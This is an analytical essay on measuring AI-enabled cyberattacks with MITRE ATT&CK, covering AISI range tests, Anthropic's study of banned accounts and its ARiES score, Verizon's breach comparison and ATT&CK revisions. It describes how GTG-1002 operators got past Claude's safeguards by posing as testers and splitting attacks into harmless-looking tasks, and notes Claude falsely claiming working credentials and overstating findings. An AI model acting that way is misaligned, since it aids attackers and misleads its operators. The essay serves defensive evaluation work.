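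Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

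AISI measures progress on The Last Ones against a fixed list of steps, but it could not do that here because the test had no planned route. It could still judge a run's success by whether the model reached the objective. This design also allows methods that ATT&CK does not list. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that it observed the models doing "original and experimental security research". An analyst could still map the runs to ATT&CK afterwards, but a new method might be filed under a broad existing entry, where it would look ordinary.

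A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models had no login credentials, but the results provide little evidence about Initial Access. A breakdown by tactic would have made this problem easier to see. AISI plans to fix the mistake and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

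The test also differed from real conditions. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network, although automated protection ran on the machines. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He adds that the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones, which seems a good reason not to dismiss the result.

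AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. RAND, an American research organisation, has studied this more directly. In an earlier RAND experiment, participants generally struggled with offensive tasks even with AI assistance, and any uplift was not statistically significant. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, conclude that the agents available by April 2026 had made offensive cyber capabilities much more accessible, even to people without special expertise. This is partly because an agent can do the work itself, so the user no longer has to understand its advice and carry it out.

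### Technique coverage and completed attacks

A model's score on an ATT&CK technique is an average over conditions that the evaluator chose, such as operating systems. Splunk's *Autonomous Adversaries* tested how well older models could explain Log Enumeration (T1654), in which an attacker searches a system's logs for useful information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 100% for Linux, 80% for macOS and 40% for Windows. GPT-4o scored 80% for macOS and 20% for Linux, its worst result. Scores varied this much by operating system even though the models only had to write explanations. A test that used only Linux would have put Claude far ahead of GPT-4o on T1654, although the two scored the same for macOS.

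An attack step with a single ATT&CK number can also vary in difficulty from one network to another. Moving to another machine may be trivial where every administrator uses the same password and very difficult where each login needs a physical key.

*From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), a study of models used for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for security flaws), maps its tasks to what it calls seven ATT&CK tactics, but these include Web Exploitation, Post-Exploitation and Active Directory Attacks, which are not ATT&CK tactics. Readers therefore can't compare its results with another study's scores for real tactics, though the categories may suit the study's purpose.

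Even accurate scores for every technique would not show whether a model can complete an attack. Suppose an attack has 32 necessary steps, and a model has the same independent chance of success at each. The model needs a success rate of about 96% per step to complete the attack 30% of the time, and about 98% to complete it 60% of the time. Two models with these rates would look almost identical on a chart of technique scores, although one would complete the attack twice as often. Real steps differ in difficulty and agents can retry, so these figures only illustrate the effect, but they help explain how a small gain in reliability can produce a jump in completed attacks.

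*Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that imitates known attackers for defence exercises, using language models to turn attack reports into chains of executable steps. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the chains averaged 27.2 steps, and 84.22% of steps ran successfully. If every step were essential and succeeded or failed independently, a chain of average length would run to completion only about 1% of the time. Across the four models tested, a mechanism for recovering from failures raised the share of successful steps from 56–71% to 74–88%. Noticing a failure and trying something else is a separate skill that no ATT&CK technique covers.

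The chains did not match the original reports very closely either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest fidelity score, 60.5% on a measure that combines precision and recall. A step can therefore run without error and still be the wrong one, or the chain can leave out something the real attackers did.

Range results have a weakness too, since they reflect the combined ability of the model and its scaffolding. Anthropic describes tests in which six models used a toolkit called Incalmo to attack ten simulated networks. Models succeeded in multistage attacks on nine of the networks. The toolkit may have supplied part of the skill, so the result doesn't show what the same models could do without it. The result is still relevant to risk because attackers can build toolkits too.

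*Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes the choice between the two designs as a trade-off between rigour and realism. Short tasks are quick to repeat, and the cause of a failure is usually easy to find. Tests of whole attacks are slower and produce fewer runs, and a failure may have many causes. But Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues that isolated tasks miss how the parts of a real campaign depend on each other. Completing a range is much stronger evidence that a model could carry out an attack alone than solving any number of single-technique challenges.

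Real attacks provide some support for this. Anthropic found that an espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025 used about as many techniques as attackers it rated medium-risk, but stood out for how an AI agent had linked the techniques together.

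## Records of real misuse coded to ATT&amp;CK

Capability tests can't show what attackers use AI for. The companies that run the models are better placed to find out, because attackers' requests pass through their systems.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had identified the accounts. The team summarised what each account had done, extracted the attack techniques from the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

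The same ATT&CK ID can stand for quite different conduct in these data. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), its yearly Data Breach Investigations Report, uses an earlier version of the dataset. Verizon explains that an account counts towards a technique if its owner had Claude either write code for the technique or carry it out as an agent. An observation of lateral movement may therefore be a script that nobody ran or a real move through a victim's network.

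Guru and colleagues describe no check of the mapping, such as a second coder, a rate of agreement or a comparison of the summaries with the original conversations. By contrast, the CyberSecEval team checked a sample of its judge model's verdicts. Guru and colleagues also don't say whether people or a model extracted the techniques. The accuracy of Anthropic's mapping is unknown, and this matters most for rare techniques. If the coding wrongly assigned a technique to 16 accounts, the false cases would make up about 3% of the 560 accounts the study found for malware development, but about 30% of the 54 it found for lateral movement.

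### Accounts and observations

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks, and the most common activity was malware development (67.3% of accounts). This is part of a wider technique, Develop Capabilities, which ranged from code that hides inside another program to tools for managing accounts automatically. The next most common activities were disguising files so that security software won't recognise them (64.7%), collecting data from a computer (55.9%) and disabling or bypassing defences (54.9%).

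Lateral movement was much rarer, but how rare depends on whether accounts or observations are counted. Of the 832 accounts, 54 (6.5%) used Claude for it, but it made up only 0.7% of the 13,873 observations, or about 97.

Lateral movement's share of observations is low partly because each account contributes almost 17 observations on average. If each of the 832 accounts had used Claude for lateral movement exactly once, and the total had stayed the same, lateral movement would still have made up only 6% of observations. A tactic with many techniques also has more chances to collect observations. Guru and colleagues count 64 techniques under defence evasion in the company-network and mobile matrices together, and observed 32 of them. An account that tried several ways of hiding its malware would add an observation for each.

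The share of accounts is therefore the better measure of how many attackers sought a given kind of help. The share of observations describes the make-up of the dataset and would change if MITRE split or merged techniques, even if the attackers did nothing differently.

Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use models more in the early stages of an attack than in the later ones. They point out that lateral movement, privilege escalation, exfiltration and impact together account for 8.7% of observations. The conclusion is probably right, since the share of accounts is also low for lateral movement, but the 8.7% figure overstates the contrast. About 22.5% of accounts used Claude for privilege escalation and impact, two tactics that together make up 5.2% of observations.

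A low share for a late attack stage also doesn't show that Claude was bad at it or refused to help. Attackers who never got into a network had no reason to ask about moving around inside it. Others may have relied on tools they already had.

### The ARiES score

Counts of techniques don't show which accounts were dangerous, so Anthropic devised the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). It scores each account from 0 to 100 by adding three components.

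- Threat, up to 35 points, covers how clear the user's malicious intent was, their technical skill, their efforts to avoid detection and any intelligence about them from other sources.
- Vulnerability, also up to 35, covers how far the model could enable the harm requested and how risky the interface was. Direct programmatic access and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, score highest because they allow automation.
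- Impact, up to 30, covers actual or potential consequences, as judged by safety classifiers and investigators.

The total score places the account in a low, medium, high or critical tier. The LLM ATT&CK Navigator, an interactive chart of the techniques, uses the scores and the ATT&CK mapping.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero on any of them makes the whole risk zero. This works for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack missing any of the three fails. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which cases deserve a defender's attention, and they give two examples in which multiplication would hide something important. In one, an inexperienced user with no malicious intent plays with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that could spread from machine to machine. In the other, somebody deliberately builds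 working malware with Claude, but investigators have found no victim yet.

Adding the points keeps both cases visible, but, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, it means the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Very different accounts can also get the same total. The accidental exploit might get 0 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact, while a determined criminal whom Claude barely helped might get 35, 5 and 10. Both total 50, although the first case calls for better safeguards in the model and the second mainly for a ban.

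### Skill, breadth and lateral movement

Security teams have traditionally judged attackers partly by their skill and by how many techniques they use. Guru and colleagues found both to be weak guides to the ARiES score. Because the score includes points for skill, they removed those points before comparing it with skill, and found a correlation of 0.28. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation each factor accounts for, which is only about 8% for skill and 7% for the number of techniques.

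Skilled attackers used only a few more techniques than unskilled ones. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports averages of about 16 for the least skilled and about 20 for the most skilled.

The true link between skill and risk may be stronger than the measured one. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and grading errors tend to weaken a correlation. For example, an expert who delegates everything in short, plain instructions could look like a beginner. The selection of accounts may also have weakened the correlation by making the accounts more alike. Anthropic had banned all of them and chose the ones with enough detail to map, which probably excluded casual users who tried one crude request and gave up.

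Guru and colleagues go further and call skill and breadth weak predictors of uplift, but ARiES doesn't measure uplift. It awards points for intent and for evading detection, which Claude didn't supply, and nobody knows what these people could have done without Claude.

The study also found no statistically distinguishable difference in risk between accounts that used only the chat interface, only direct programmatic access or only coding tools. This is surprising because ARiES gives extra points for the last two. Those points may be few, or the chat-only accounts may have scored higher on other parts of ARiES. Because 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, the comparison groups may also have been too small to reveal a modest difference.

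Lateral movement was the best marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Stealing stored passwords and planting web shells (programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely) were also much more common among the highest-risk accounts.

Part of this link may come from how the score is calculated. Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement, password theft and web shells as activities that "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If that means Anthropic assigned extra points to these techniques, accounts that used them would automatically score higher. The phrase could instead mean that such accounts happened to score high. Even then, the vulnerability and impact components depend on what harm the user requested, so an operation inside a victim's network would earn more points than a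 draft script. When the team recalculated the scores without the skill points, the ranking hardly changed and the top six accounts stayed in the same order. They report no similar recalculation without the points that depend on technique.

Some of the markers are also based on very few cases. Remote services, the technique of logging in to other machines over a network, was three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group. But fewer than 12 accounts used Claude for it, so a few of them could have produced that ratio.

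### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

The accounts' activity changed far less than their scores. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Activity shifted somewhat towards work inside networks. Account Discovery, in which an attacker looks for user accounts on a compromised system, rose by 8.9%, while Develop Capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. These shifts are consistent with attackers moving on to riskier work, but they look small compared with the 1.7-fold increase in the share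 of medium-or-higher accounts.

The threshold may have made a modest change look larger. The share of accounts above it rose from a third to over half, so many accounts must have scored close to it. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a rise of about six points in the average would produce the whole increase.

Better detection could add those points without any change in attackers' behaviour. An additive score rises when investigators find more evidence, such as a victim they would have missed six months earlier. The vulnerability component also depends on what the model can do, so the same request would score higher if a newer version of Claude could help more with it. Rescoring a sample of the early accounts with the later detection methods would help separate these explanations from a real change in behaviour.

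Verizon's version of the data, which ran to February 2026, covered 793 accounts. Fewer than 1% of them, at most seven, were in the high or critical tiers, so the change was almost certainly a move from low to medium risk. Verizon describes the rating as based on detection hits, skill and platform. That doesn't quite match ARiES, so Verizon may have used an earlier version of the score.

Since the study, Anthropic has expanded its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high scores, so it will presumably find more accounts that use them. A repeat of the study could show another rise for that reason alone.

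### Verizon's comparison with actual breaches

Verizon had a large collection of security incidents at real organisations, which Anthropic lacked, so it could compare Anthropic's records with those incidents. It looked first at how attackers get in. Of the 837 observations of AI-assisted initial access, 44% were phishing and 32% were exploitation of software vulnerabilities.

In breaches, the order was reversed. According to Verizon, exploiting vulnerabilities had become the most common way in, at 31%, while phishing was at 16%, the same as a year earlier. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations like those in its data, though it could be helping criminals defraud individuals, whom the report doesn't cover. Lukošiūtė and Swanda drew a similar conclusion from the 2023 phishing figures.

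The breach figures are only moderate evidence for this. The 16% is phishing's share of breaches, not its success rate, and it can stay level while phishing breaches increase, as long as other breaches increase as fast. The incidents in Verizon's data also date from October 2024 to November 2025, so they would not show any effect that appeared in the last months of Anthropic's data.

Verizon also asked whether attackers were using AI for techniques that few had managed before. MITRE lists known malware and hacking tools along with the techniques each one uses. For each technique in Anthropic's data, Verizon counted how many of these programs use it, and called the technique rare if at most one did. The median observation involved a technique used by 55 known programs. Fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a rare technique, such as the form of Pre-OS Boot that tampers with a computer's firmware.

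Verizon concludes that AI was mainly helping attackers do familiar things that defenders already know how to detect, but faster and on a larger scale. This result is useful, and a plain list of techniques would not have revealed it. But as Verizon acknowledges, the method can't find techniques missing from ATT&CK. It also can't find new ways of carrying out old techniques.

Verizon based its rarity measure on 9,897 observations, nearly 4,000 fewer than Anthropic's total of 13,873. Anthropic's version covers one more month and only 39 more accounts, which can't plausibly explain the gap. Verizon must have left some observations out or counted them differently, so its 2.5% doesn't necessarily hold for Anthropic's full total.

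### Attackers outside the sample

These figures cover only people who used Claude, were caught and left a detailed record. They exclude attackers who used another company's model, ran an openly released one on their own computers, or went undetected by Anthropic. Careful attackers are probably under-represented because they are harder to detect. A technique could also have a high share because Anthropic's safeguards are good at spotting it.

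Anthropic has argued that its experience probably reflects how attackers use other leading models. That is plausible for basic tasks such as writing malware, which any good programming model can help with. It is less certain for the share of cases involving each technique, since a model that refuses more requests about phishing, or has no popular coding agent, would attract different users. Verizon notes that other security teams, including Google's, have reported a growing number of hacking tools with language models built into how they work. Comparing those reports with Anthropic's figures would require both to use the same rules for choosing cases and assigning techniques.

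Case studies are even more selective. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In a news story carried by the broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic cautions that these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, the report claims that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. A few striking cases can show that some lone criminals now work at the same level as state-sponsored hackers, but not how many do. The 832 accounts are better evidence on that point, despite their faults.

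### The GTG-1002 campaign

The most serious case in the June study is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002 and believes the group is sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

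The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own, gave them to several instances of Claude Code, and used the results to decide what to do next. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's neutral prompts imitate this situation.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw, preparing an attack on it and exploring the network behind it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People still chose the targets, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take.

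Claude claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regards these mistakes as still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

GTG-1002 received the maximum ARiES score of 100, although its campaign looks ordinary when measured by ATT&CK techniques. Guru and colleagues recorded 30 techniques across 13 tactics, similar to the profiles of dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. They attribute the difference to how the group linked its techniques, and say ATT&CK has no entries for such links.

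The contrast is good evidence that counting techniques is a poor way to rank attackers. The score of 100 adds less evidence, because Anthropic had already called the campaign unprecedented seven months before it published ARiES. GTG-1002 is also a poor example of AI making skill unnecessary. The maximum scores for the three components add up to exactly 100, so the group must have received full marks for threat, which includes skill. Anthropic also described the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated.

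Outsiders have found the campaign hard to verify. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article on a University of Melbourne website, points out that Anthropic's report contains no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the addresses of the attacking computers, that other organisations could look for in their own records. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, made the same complaint and added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. His second point is consistent with Anthropic's account, which describes the group as relying mostly on open-source tools and putting its effort into connecting them. ATT&CK numbers can't replace the missing indicators, because an entry such as Valid Accounts fits many unrelated intrusions.

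The campaign offers a rare chance to compare two mappings of the same events. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, its ATT&CK page on GTG-1002, lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques. Guru and colleagues give ATT&CK numbers for only three of their 30: logging in to other machines through the remote service SSH, exploiting remote services, and compressing or encrypting stolen data before removal. MITRE's list includes none of these three.

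Anthropic and MITRE may have coded the campaign differently because they had different evidence. MITRE cites Anthropic's public report, which includes no ATT&CK numbers and leaves out many technical details, whereas Anthropic could consult its own records. They may also have interpreted some of the same actions differently. MITRE's summary mentions lateral movement, but its list records the use of stolen credentials on internal systems under Valid Accounts, which is not a Lateral Movement technique. If Anthropic had coded the campaign as MITRE did, its highest-scoring attacker would have lacked the study's best marker of a high-risk account.

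## How ATT&amp;CK has been revised for attacks that use AI

Anthropic and MITRE recorded different techniques for GTG-1002, although both used ATT&CK. The catalogue has also changed since Anthropic coded its 832 accounts to version 18. MITRE replaced that version on 28 April 2026, five weeks before Anthropic published the study, and released version 20 in October. The new versions give separate numbers to some uses of AI, but they make results coded to version 18 harder to compare with newer results.

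### Entries for attackers' use of AI

Before version 19, ATT&CK had a sub-technique called Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007), which covered attackers obtaining access to AI tools and services but not what they did with them. Version 19 added two techniques, Query Public AI Services (T1682) and Generate Content (T1683), that come closer to describing how attackers use AI.

MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) places technique T1682 under Reconnaissance. In this technique, attackers use a publicly accessible AI service, such as a language model, to collect and analyse public information about a target. They might ask what software a company runs, or who its business partners are, to make a fraudulent email sound plausible. They might also look for damaging information about someone they want to blackmail.

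MITRE documents two cases, both fairly modest. APT42, a hacking group linked to Iran, used language models to find official email addresses and research potential business partners. Kimsuky, a group linked to North Korea, used them to identify think tanks, government organisations and experts as phishing targets. Both groups could have done this with a search engine, which ATT&CK covers under a separate technique, Search Open Websites/Domains. MITRE justifies the new entry, T1682, by the scale at which AI services can combine and analyse information. The same question could count as one technique when an attacker types it into a search engine and as another when they ask a chatbot. T1682 is therefore useful for recording AI use, but it isn't evidence that the attacker did anything new.

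T1683 belongs to the Resource Development tactic. The technique's name doesn't mention AI, so a count of T1683 may include material that people produced without AI.

A technique's inclusion in ATT&CK does not prove that attackers already use it, because MITRE's curators can also add methods that only professional testers have demonstrated. SCYTHE, a company that sells attack-simulation software, treats the two additions as such proof, arguing that MITRE never adds techniques to ATT&CK based on speculation. SCYTHE's conclusion holds for T1682, since MITRE names two groups that have used it.

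How often T1682 appears in a dataset depends heavily on who collected the data. MITRE's *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026) explains that much of the activity happens where the target can't see it, and suggests watching for related stages such as Initial Access instead. A company searching its own logs will almost never find T1682, while an AI provider can see it directly. The problem is even clearer with T1588.007, which arguably applies to all 832 accounts in Anthropic's study because they all had access to Claude, so it couldn't distinguish them. The same label would probably be rare in a collection of breach reports, because victims seldom learn whether the attacker used a model.

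### Additions in version 20

Between versions 19 and 20, the Enterprise matrix grew by five techniques and four sub-techniques. MITRE describes some of the new techniques as "AI-focused and AI-enabled". *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, an independent study guide by Rees, marks three techniques as new: Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698), Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) and Anti-Automation Evasion (T1696).

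Prompt injection means giving an AI system text that it follows as instructions. The attacker can enter the text directly or plant it in something the system will read, which is called indirect prompt injection. MITRE already had an entry for the indirect form in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Indirect* gives the example of text or multimedia taken from databases or websites. An ATT&CK entry that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces also mentions attackers using invisible characters to hide prompt injections in emails and documents.

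The two prompt injection entries make the boundary between ATT&CK and ATLAS less clear. An evaluator who writes a prompt for every technique in version 20 will ask the model for help with attacking other AI systems. An evaluator who did the same with version 18 would have written no separate prompts for this, so the two sets of results would differ in subject as well as in the number of prompts.

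Anti-Automation Evasion is harder to classify because its name suggests ways of getting past checks that block automated programs, which an attacker could do with or without AI.

Version 20 also adds a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. This is very likely the intrusion described in *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* by Dragos, a security company that specialises in industrial systems. Dragos reports that an unidentified attacker used commercial AI to compromise 11 government organisations and a municipal water utility between December 2025 and February 2026. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Gambit Security investigated the wider campaign and asked Dragos to help with the utility, which serves the Monterrey area. Dragos examined more than 350 files and other traces of the attack.

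### Does ATT&CK need an entry for orchestration?

Guru and colleagues argue that ATT&CK has no identifiers for the behavior that distinguishes the most dangerous attackers, such as an AI agent running an attack from start to finish, changing course in real time, selecting targets itself or carrying out steps with no human involved. ATT&CK can record each step of such an attack, but not that an agent chose the steps and linked them. They want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing ones, and in June 2026 they reported that Anthropic was discussing this with MITRE.

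Others think ATT&CK's existing entries are enough to describe attacks that use AI. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) points out that ATT&CK describes behaviour, not particular tools. On this view, AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but doesn't change the underlying actions. An AI agent that logs in with a stolen password is still using the Valid Accounts technique, and the targeted company can respond as it would to a human attacker.

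Anthropic's own data give this view some support, because all 13,873 observations fitted existing ATT&CK entries. Verizon also found very few rare techniques among them. But Anthropic broke each account's activity into separate actions and then looked for an entry to match each one. This leaves out the links between actions, so every observation could have fitted an existing entry even if those links were the only new thing about the attacks.

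The Mexican breach illustrates the disagreement. Dragos concludes that current AI models provide no novel capabilities specific to industrial systems, which fits the view that existing techniques suffice. But it also reports that the AI identified a neighbouring industrial environment without being prompted about such systems, and it considers this, rather than the attack's sophistication, the intrusion's distinguishing feature. An analyst could file the discovery under an existing technique, but the technique number wouldn't show that the idea came from the model. That matters for assessing risk, because an attacker who knows nothing about water utilities becomes more dangerous if the model can recognise a utility's control systems unprompted.

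MITRE defines techniques as "how" an attacker achieves a tactical goal "by performing an action". Orchestration fits this definition poorly because it consists of choosing and ordering many actions with different goals. But some existing techniques are already defined partly by how the attacker works. Automated Collection (T1119), for example, covers gathering data by automated means. T1682 also depends on the tool, and MITRE added it even though victims can rarely observe it. These precedents weaken two possible objections to adding autonomous operation as a technique: that it is a method of working rather than an action, and that defenders couldn't see it.

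Deciding what counts as autonomous would be more difficult. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude did most of the tactical work, but people approved the important steps. A yes-or-no label would group that campaign either with attacks that no human supervised or with attacks in which someone asked a chatbot for a single script. MITRE could add a field to each recorded action showing whether a person or an AI system chose it and whether anyone approved it. This wouldn't change the existing technique counts, but it would require detailed logs, which AI companies often have and victims usually don't.

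Version 20 doesn't seem to meet Anthropic's request. In the prompt injection techniques, the AI system is the target of the attack, not the one directing it. There are still 15 Enterprise tactics, and MITRE mentions neither orchestration nor a cross-cutting category in its summary of the biggest changes. One of the release's other new techniques could come closer to what Anthropic wants, but MITRE would probably have included such a change in its summary.

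So far, MITRE has recorded attacks of this kind as campaigns, including GTG-1002, whose page has "AI-orchestrated" in the title. A campaign page can describe in prose how an agent linked the steps, but a researcher studying 832 accounts can't count prose descriptions as easily as technique numbers.

### What a new version does to old results

Adding a technique leaves most earlier results usable, though a study coded to version 18 can't show how common T1682 was. Splitting a category makes earlier results harder to use, as when MITRE divided the Enterprise tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment in version 19.

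According to Cyber Security 360's *MITRE ATT&CK v19*, Defense Evasion had grown to more than 40 techniques with no common goal. Some hide the attack while the security software keeps working normally, for instance by making a malicious file look like part of the operating system, and others attack the security software itself. MITRE argued that grouping the two together made it harder for defenders to set priorities.

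MITRE also retired the technique Impair Defenses (T1562). Hermes Codex, an unofficial analysis, describes it as merged into Disable or Modify Tools (T1685). That account seems incomplete, because Cymulate, a company that sells security testing, lists a new entry for tampering with the Windows firewall under a separate technique, T1686. Rees's matrix also has separate techniques for restarting a computer in safe mode and for downgrade attacks, which force a system to use older, less secure versions of its features.

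Anthropic found Defense Evasion in 84.4% of accounts and T1562 in 54.9%, but neither figure has an equivalent in version 19 of ATT&CK. The table shows why, using two invented groups of 100 accounts.

| Accounts out of 100 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Only hid from defences | 29 | 4 |
| Only impaired defences | 5 | 15 |
| Did both | 50 | 65 |
| Version 18: Defense Evasion | 84 | 84 |
| Version 18: Impair Defenses (T1562) | 55 | 55 |
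| Version 19: Stealth | 79 | 69 |
| Version 19: Defense Impairment | 55 | 80 |

In Group B, 25 accounts impaired defences only in ways that version 18 filed under other techniques. The version 18 figures are 84 and 55 for both groups, so they can't be used to tell the groups apart. Under version 19, Stealth is the more common tactic in Group A, and Defense Impairment is the more common in Group B.

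Anthropic reported disguised files (T1027) in 64.7% of accounts, and that technique now belongs to Stealth, so the share for Stealth should lie between 64.7% and 84.4%. If everything in T1562 moved to Defense Impairment, that tactic's share lies between 54.9% and 84.4%. The ranges overlap too much to show which tactic was more common. They are also slightly inexact, because Anthropic's study included techniques from the mobile matrix, where MITRE did not make the split.

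To get exact figures, Anthropic would have to check each observation against the new list. Software could do much of this, since no technique appears under both Stealth and Defense Impairment in Rees's version 20 matrix. But an observation with only the general label T1562 doesn't show whether the attacker tampered with a firewall or another tool. T1682 poses a similar problem, because Anthropic would have filed that behaviour under a different label. For these cases, someone would have to reread the account summaries.

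The tactic numbers can also make comparisons between versions misleading. According to Cymulate, Stealth has the identifier TA0005, and Defense Impairment has a new one, TA0112. TA0005 used to belong to Defense Evasion, so a program that compares versions by number would match the old, broad category with the narrower new one. For Group B, it would show a drop from 84% to 69% even though the accounts were the same. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* also notes that attackers did not change their behaviour on the day of the release.

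Tests of models have the same difficulty. CyberSecEval has 100 prompts on evasion. If a model complied with 40 of them, readers couldn't tell from the total whether it had mostly helped people hide or helped them disable security software. A benchmark with a single challenge for Defense Evasion could count as covering all 14 tactics of version 18, but that challenge might fit only one of the two tactics that replaced Defense Evasion. Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by publishing results for each prompt or challenge, along with the ATT&CK version they used. MITRE keeps old versions of its website online, so readers can still look up what a label meant at the time.

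It also helps to use one version throughout a study, as Anthropic did. MITRE released versions 17 and 18 while Anthropic was collecting its data. If Anthropic had coded each account using whichever version was current, some of the differences between the first and second halves of the year could have come from changes to ATT&CK.

### High coverage with shallow detection

Security teams also use ATT&CK to track which attacks they can detect, and the resulting coverage figures can mislead in much the same way as test scores. Version 19's Enterprise matrix has 697 entries (222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques), and MITRE lists the same number of detection strategies, which SCYTHE calls "a catalog of specific ways to catch them". The strategy for T1682 only warns that defenders will mostly be unable to see it. A company that counted every technique with a detection strategy as covered would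 therefore include T1682, despite having no means of detecting it.

A working alarm may also catch only one of several ways to carry out a technique. Richard Struse, who co-founded MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, now works for Tidal Cyber, which helps defenders model procedures, the exact steps attackers take. The company argues that mapping defences to techniques gave organisations a shared language but "does not model how attacks actually succeed" (Tidal Cyber, 2026). This announcement is weak evidence of how large the problem is, because it contains no measurements and the company sells a product built on the idea.

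The argument holds even without the company's figures. Suppose there are ten techniques, each with five common procedures, and a company can detect one procedure for each technique. It can report 100% technique coverage while detecting only 10 of the 50 procedures, or 20%.

Broad coverage still helps. If an attacker used all ten techniques and picked a procedure for each at random, the company would miss the whole attack only about 11% of the time. But real attackers don't choose at random. One who knows which procedures set off alarms can avoid them, and an AI agent that can rewrite its tools quickly may make this easier.

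An AI model that completes one lateral movement task has shown that it can move through at least one kind of network, which may be all an attacker needs. A model that fails the task may still succeed with another procedure that nobody tested. Testing only a few procedures is therefore a bigger problem for a developer who wants to show that a model is safe than for an evaluator who wants to show that it is dangerous. Splunk's results for searching system logs illustrate the risk, since the same model's score varied so much by operating system.

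## Estimating risk from attack stages and weakness counts

ATT&CK lists the stages of an attack but gives no probabilities for them, so an evaluator has to supply the numbers. The simplest way to estimate risk is to treat the attack as a chain and multiply the chances of success at each step.

### A chain of five steps

Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of success at reconnaissance, 80% at getting in, 50% at gaining higher privileges, 20% at moving to the right machine and 90% at taking the data. The chance of completing the attack is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 6.5%. If an AI system made reconnaissance certain to succeed, the overall chance would rise only to 7.2%. If it doubled the chance of moving to the right machine, the overall chance would double to 13.0%.

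Doubling the chance of success at any step would double the total, but a step already at 90% cannot double. Perfect reconnaissance can raise the total by only a ninth, whereas perfect lateral movement would raise it fivefold, to 32.4%. Help with easy steps can still matter if it lets the attacker try more often. At 6.5% per target, an attacker who tries 20 similar targets has about a 74% chance of succeeding against at least one.

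Multiplying these percentages assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next. This is rarely true, because a badly run network tends to be weak in several places. Suppose half of all networks are weak and half are strong, and an attacker succeeds at each of two steps 90% of the time on weak networks and 10% on strong ones. Each step succeeds 50% of the time on average, and multiplying those averages gives 25%. The actual chance of completing both steps is 41%, because most attackers who get past the first step are on a weak network.

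Dependence can also make the product too high. An intruder who sets off an alarm while getting in will find every later step harder. A simple chain leaves out retries and alternative routes, which help the attacker.

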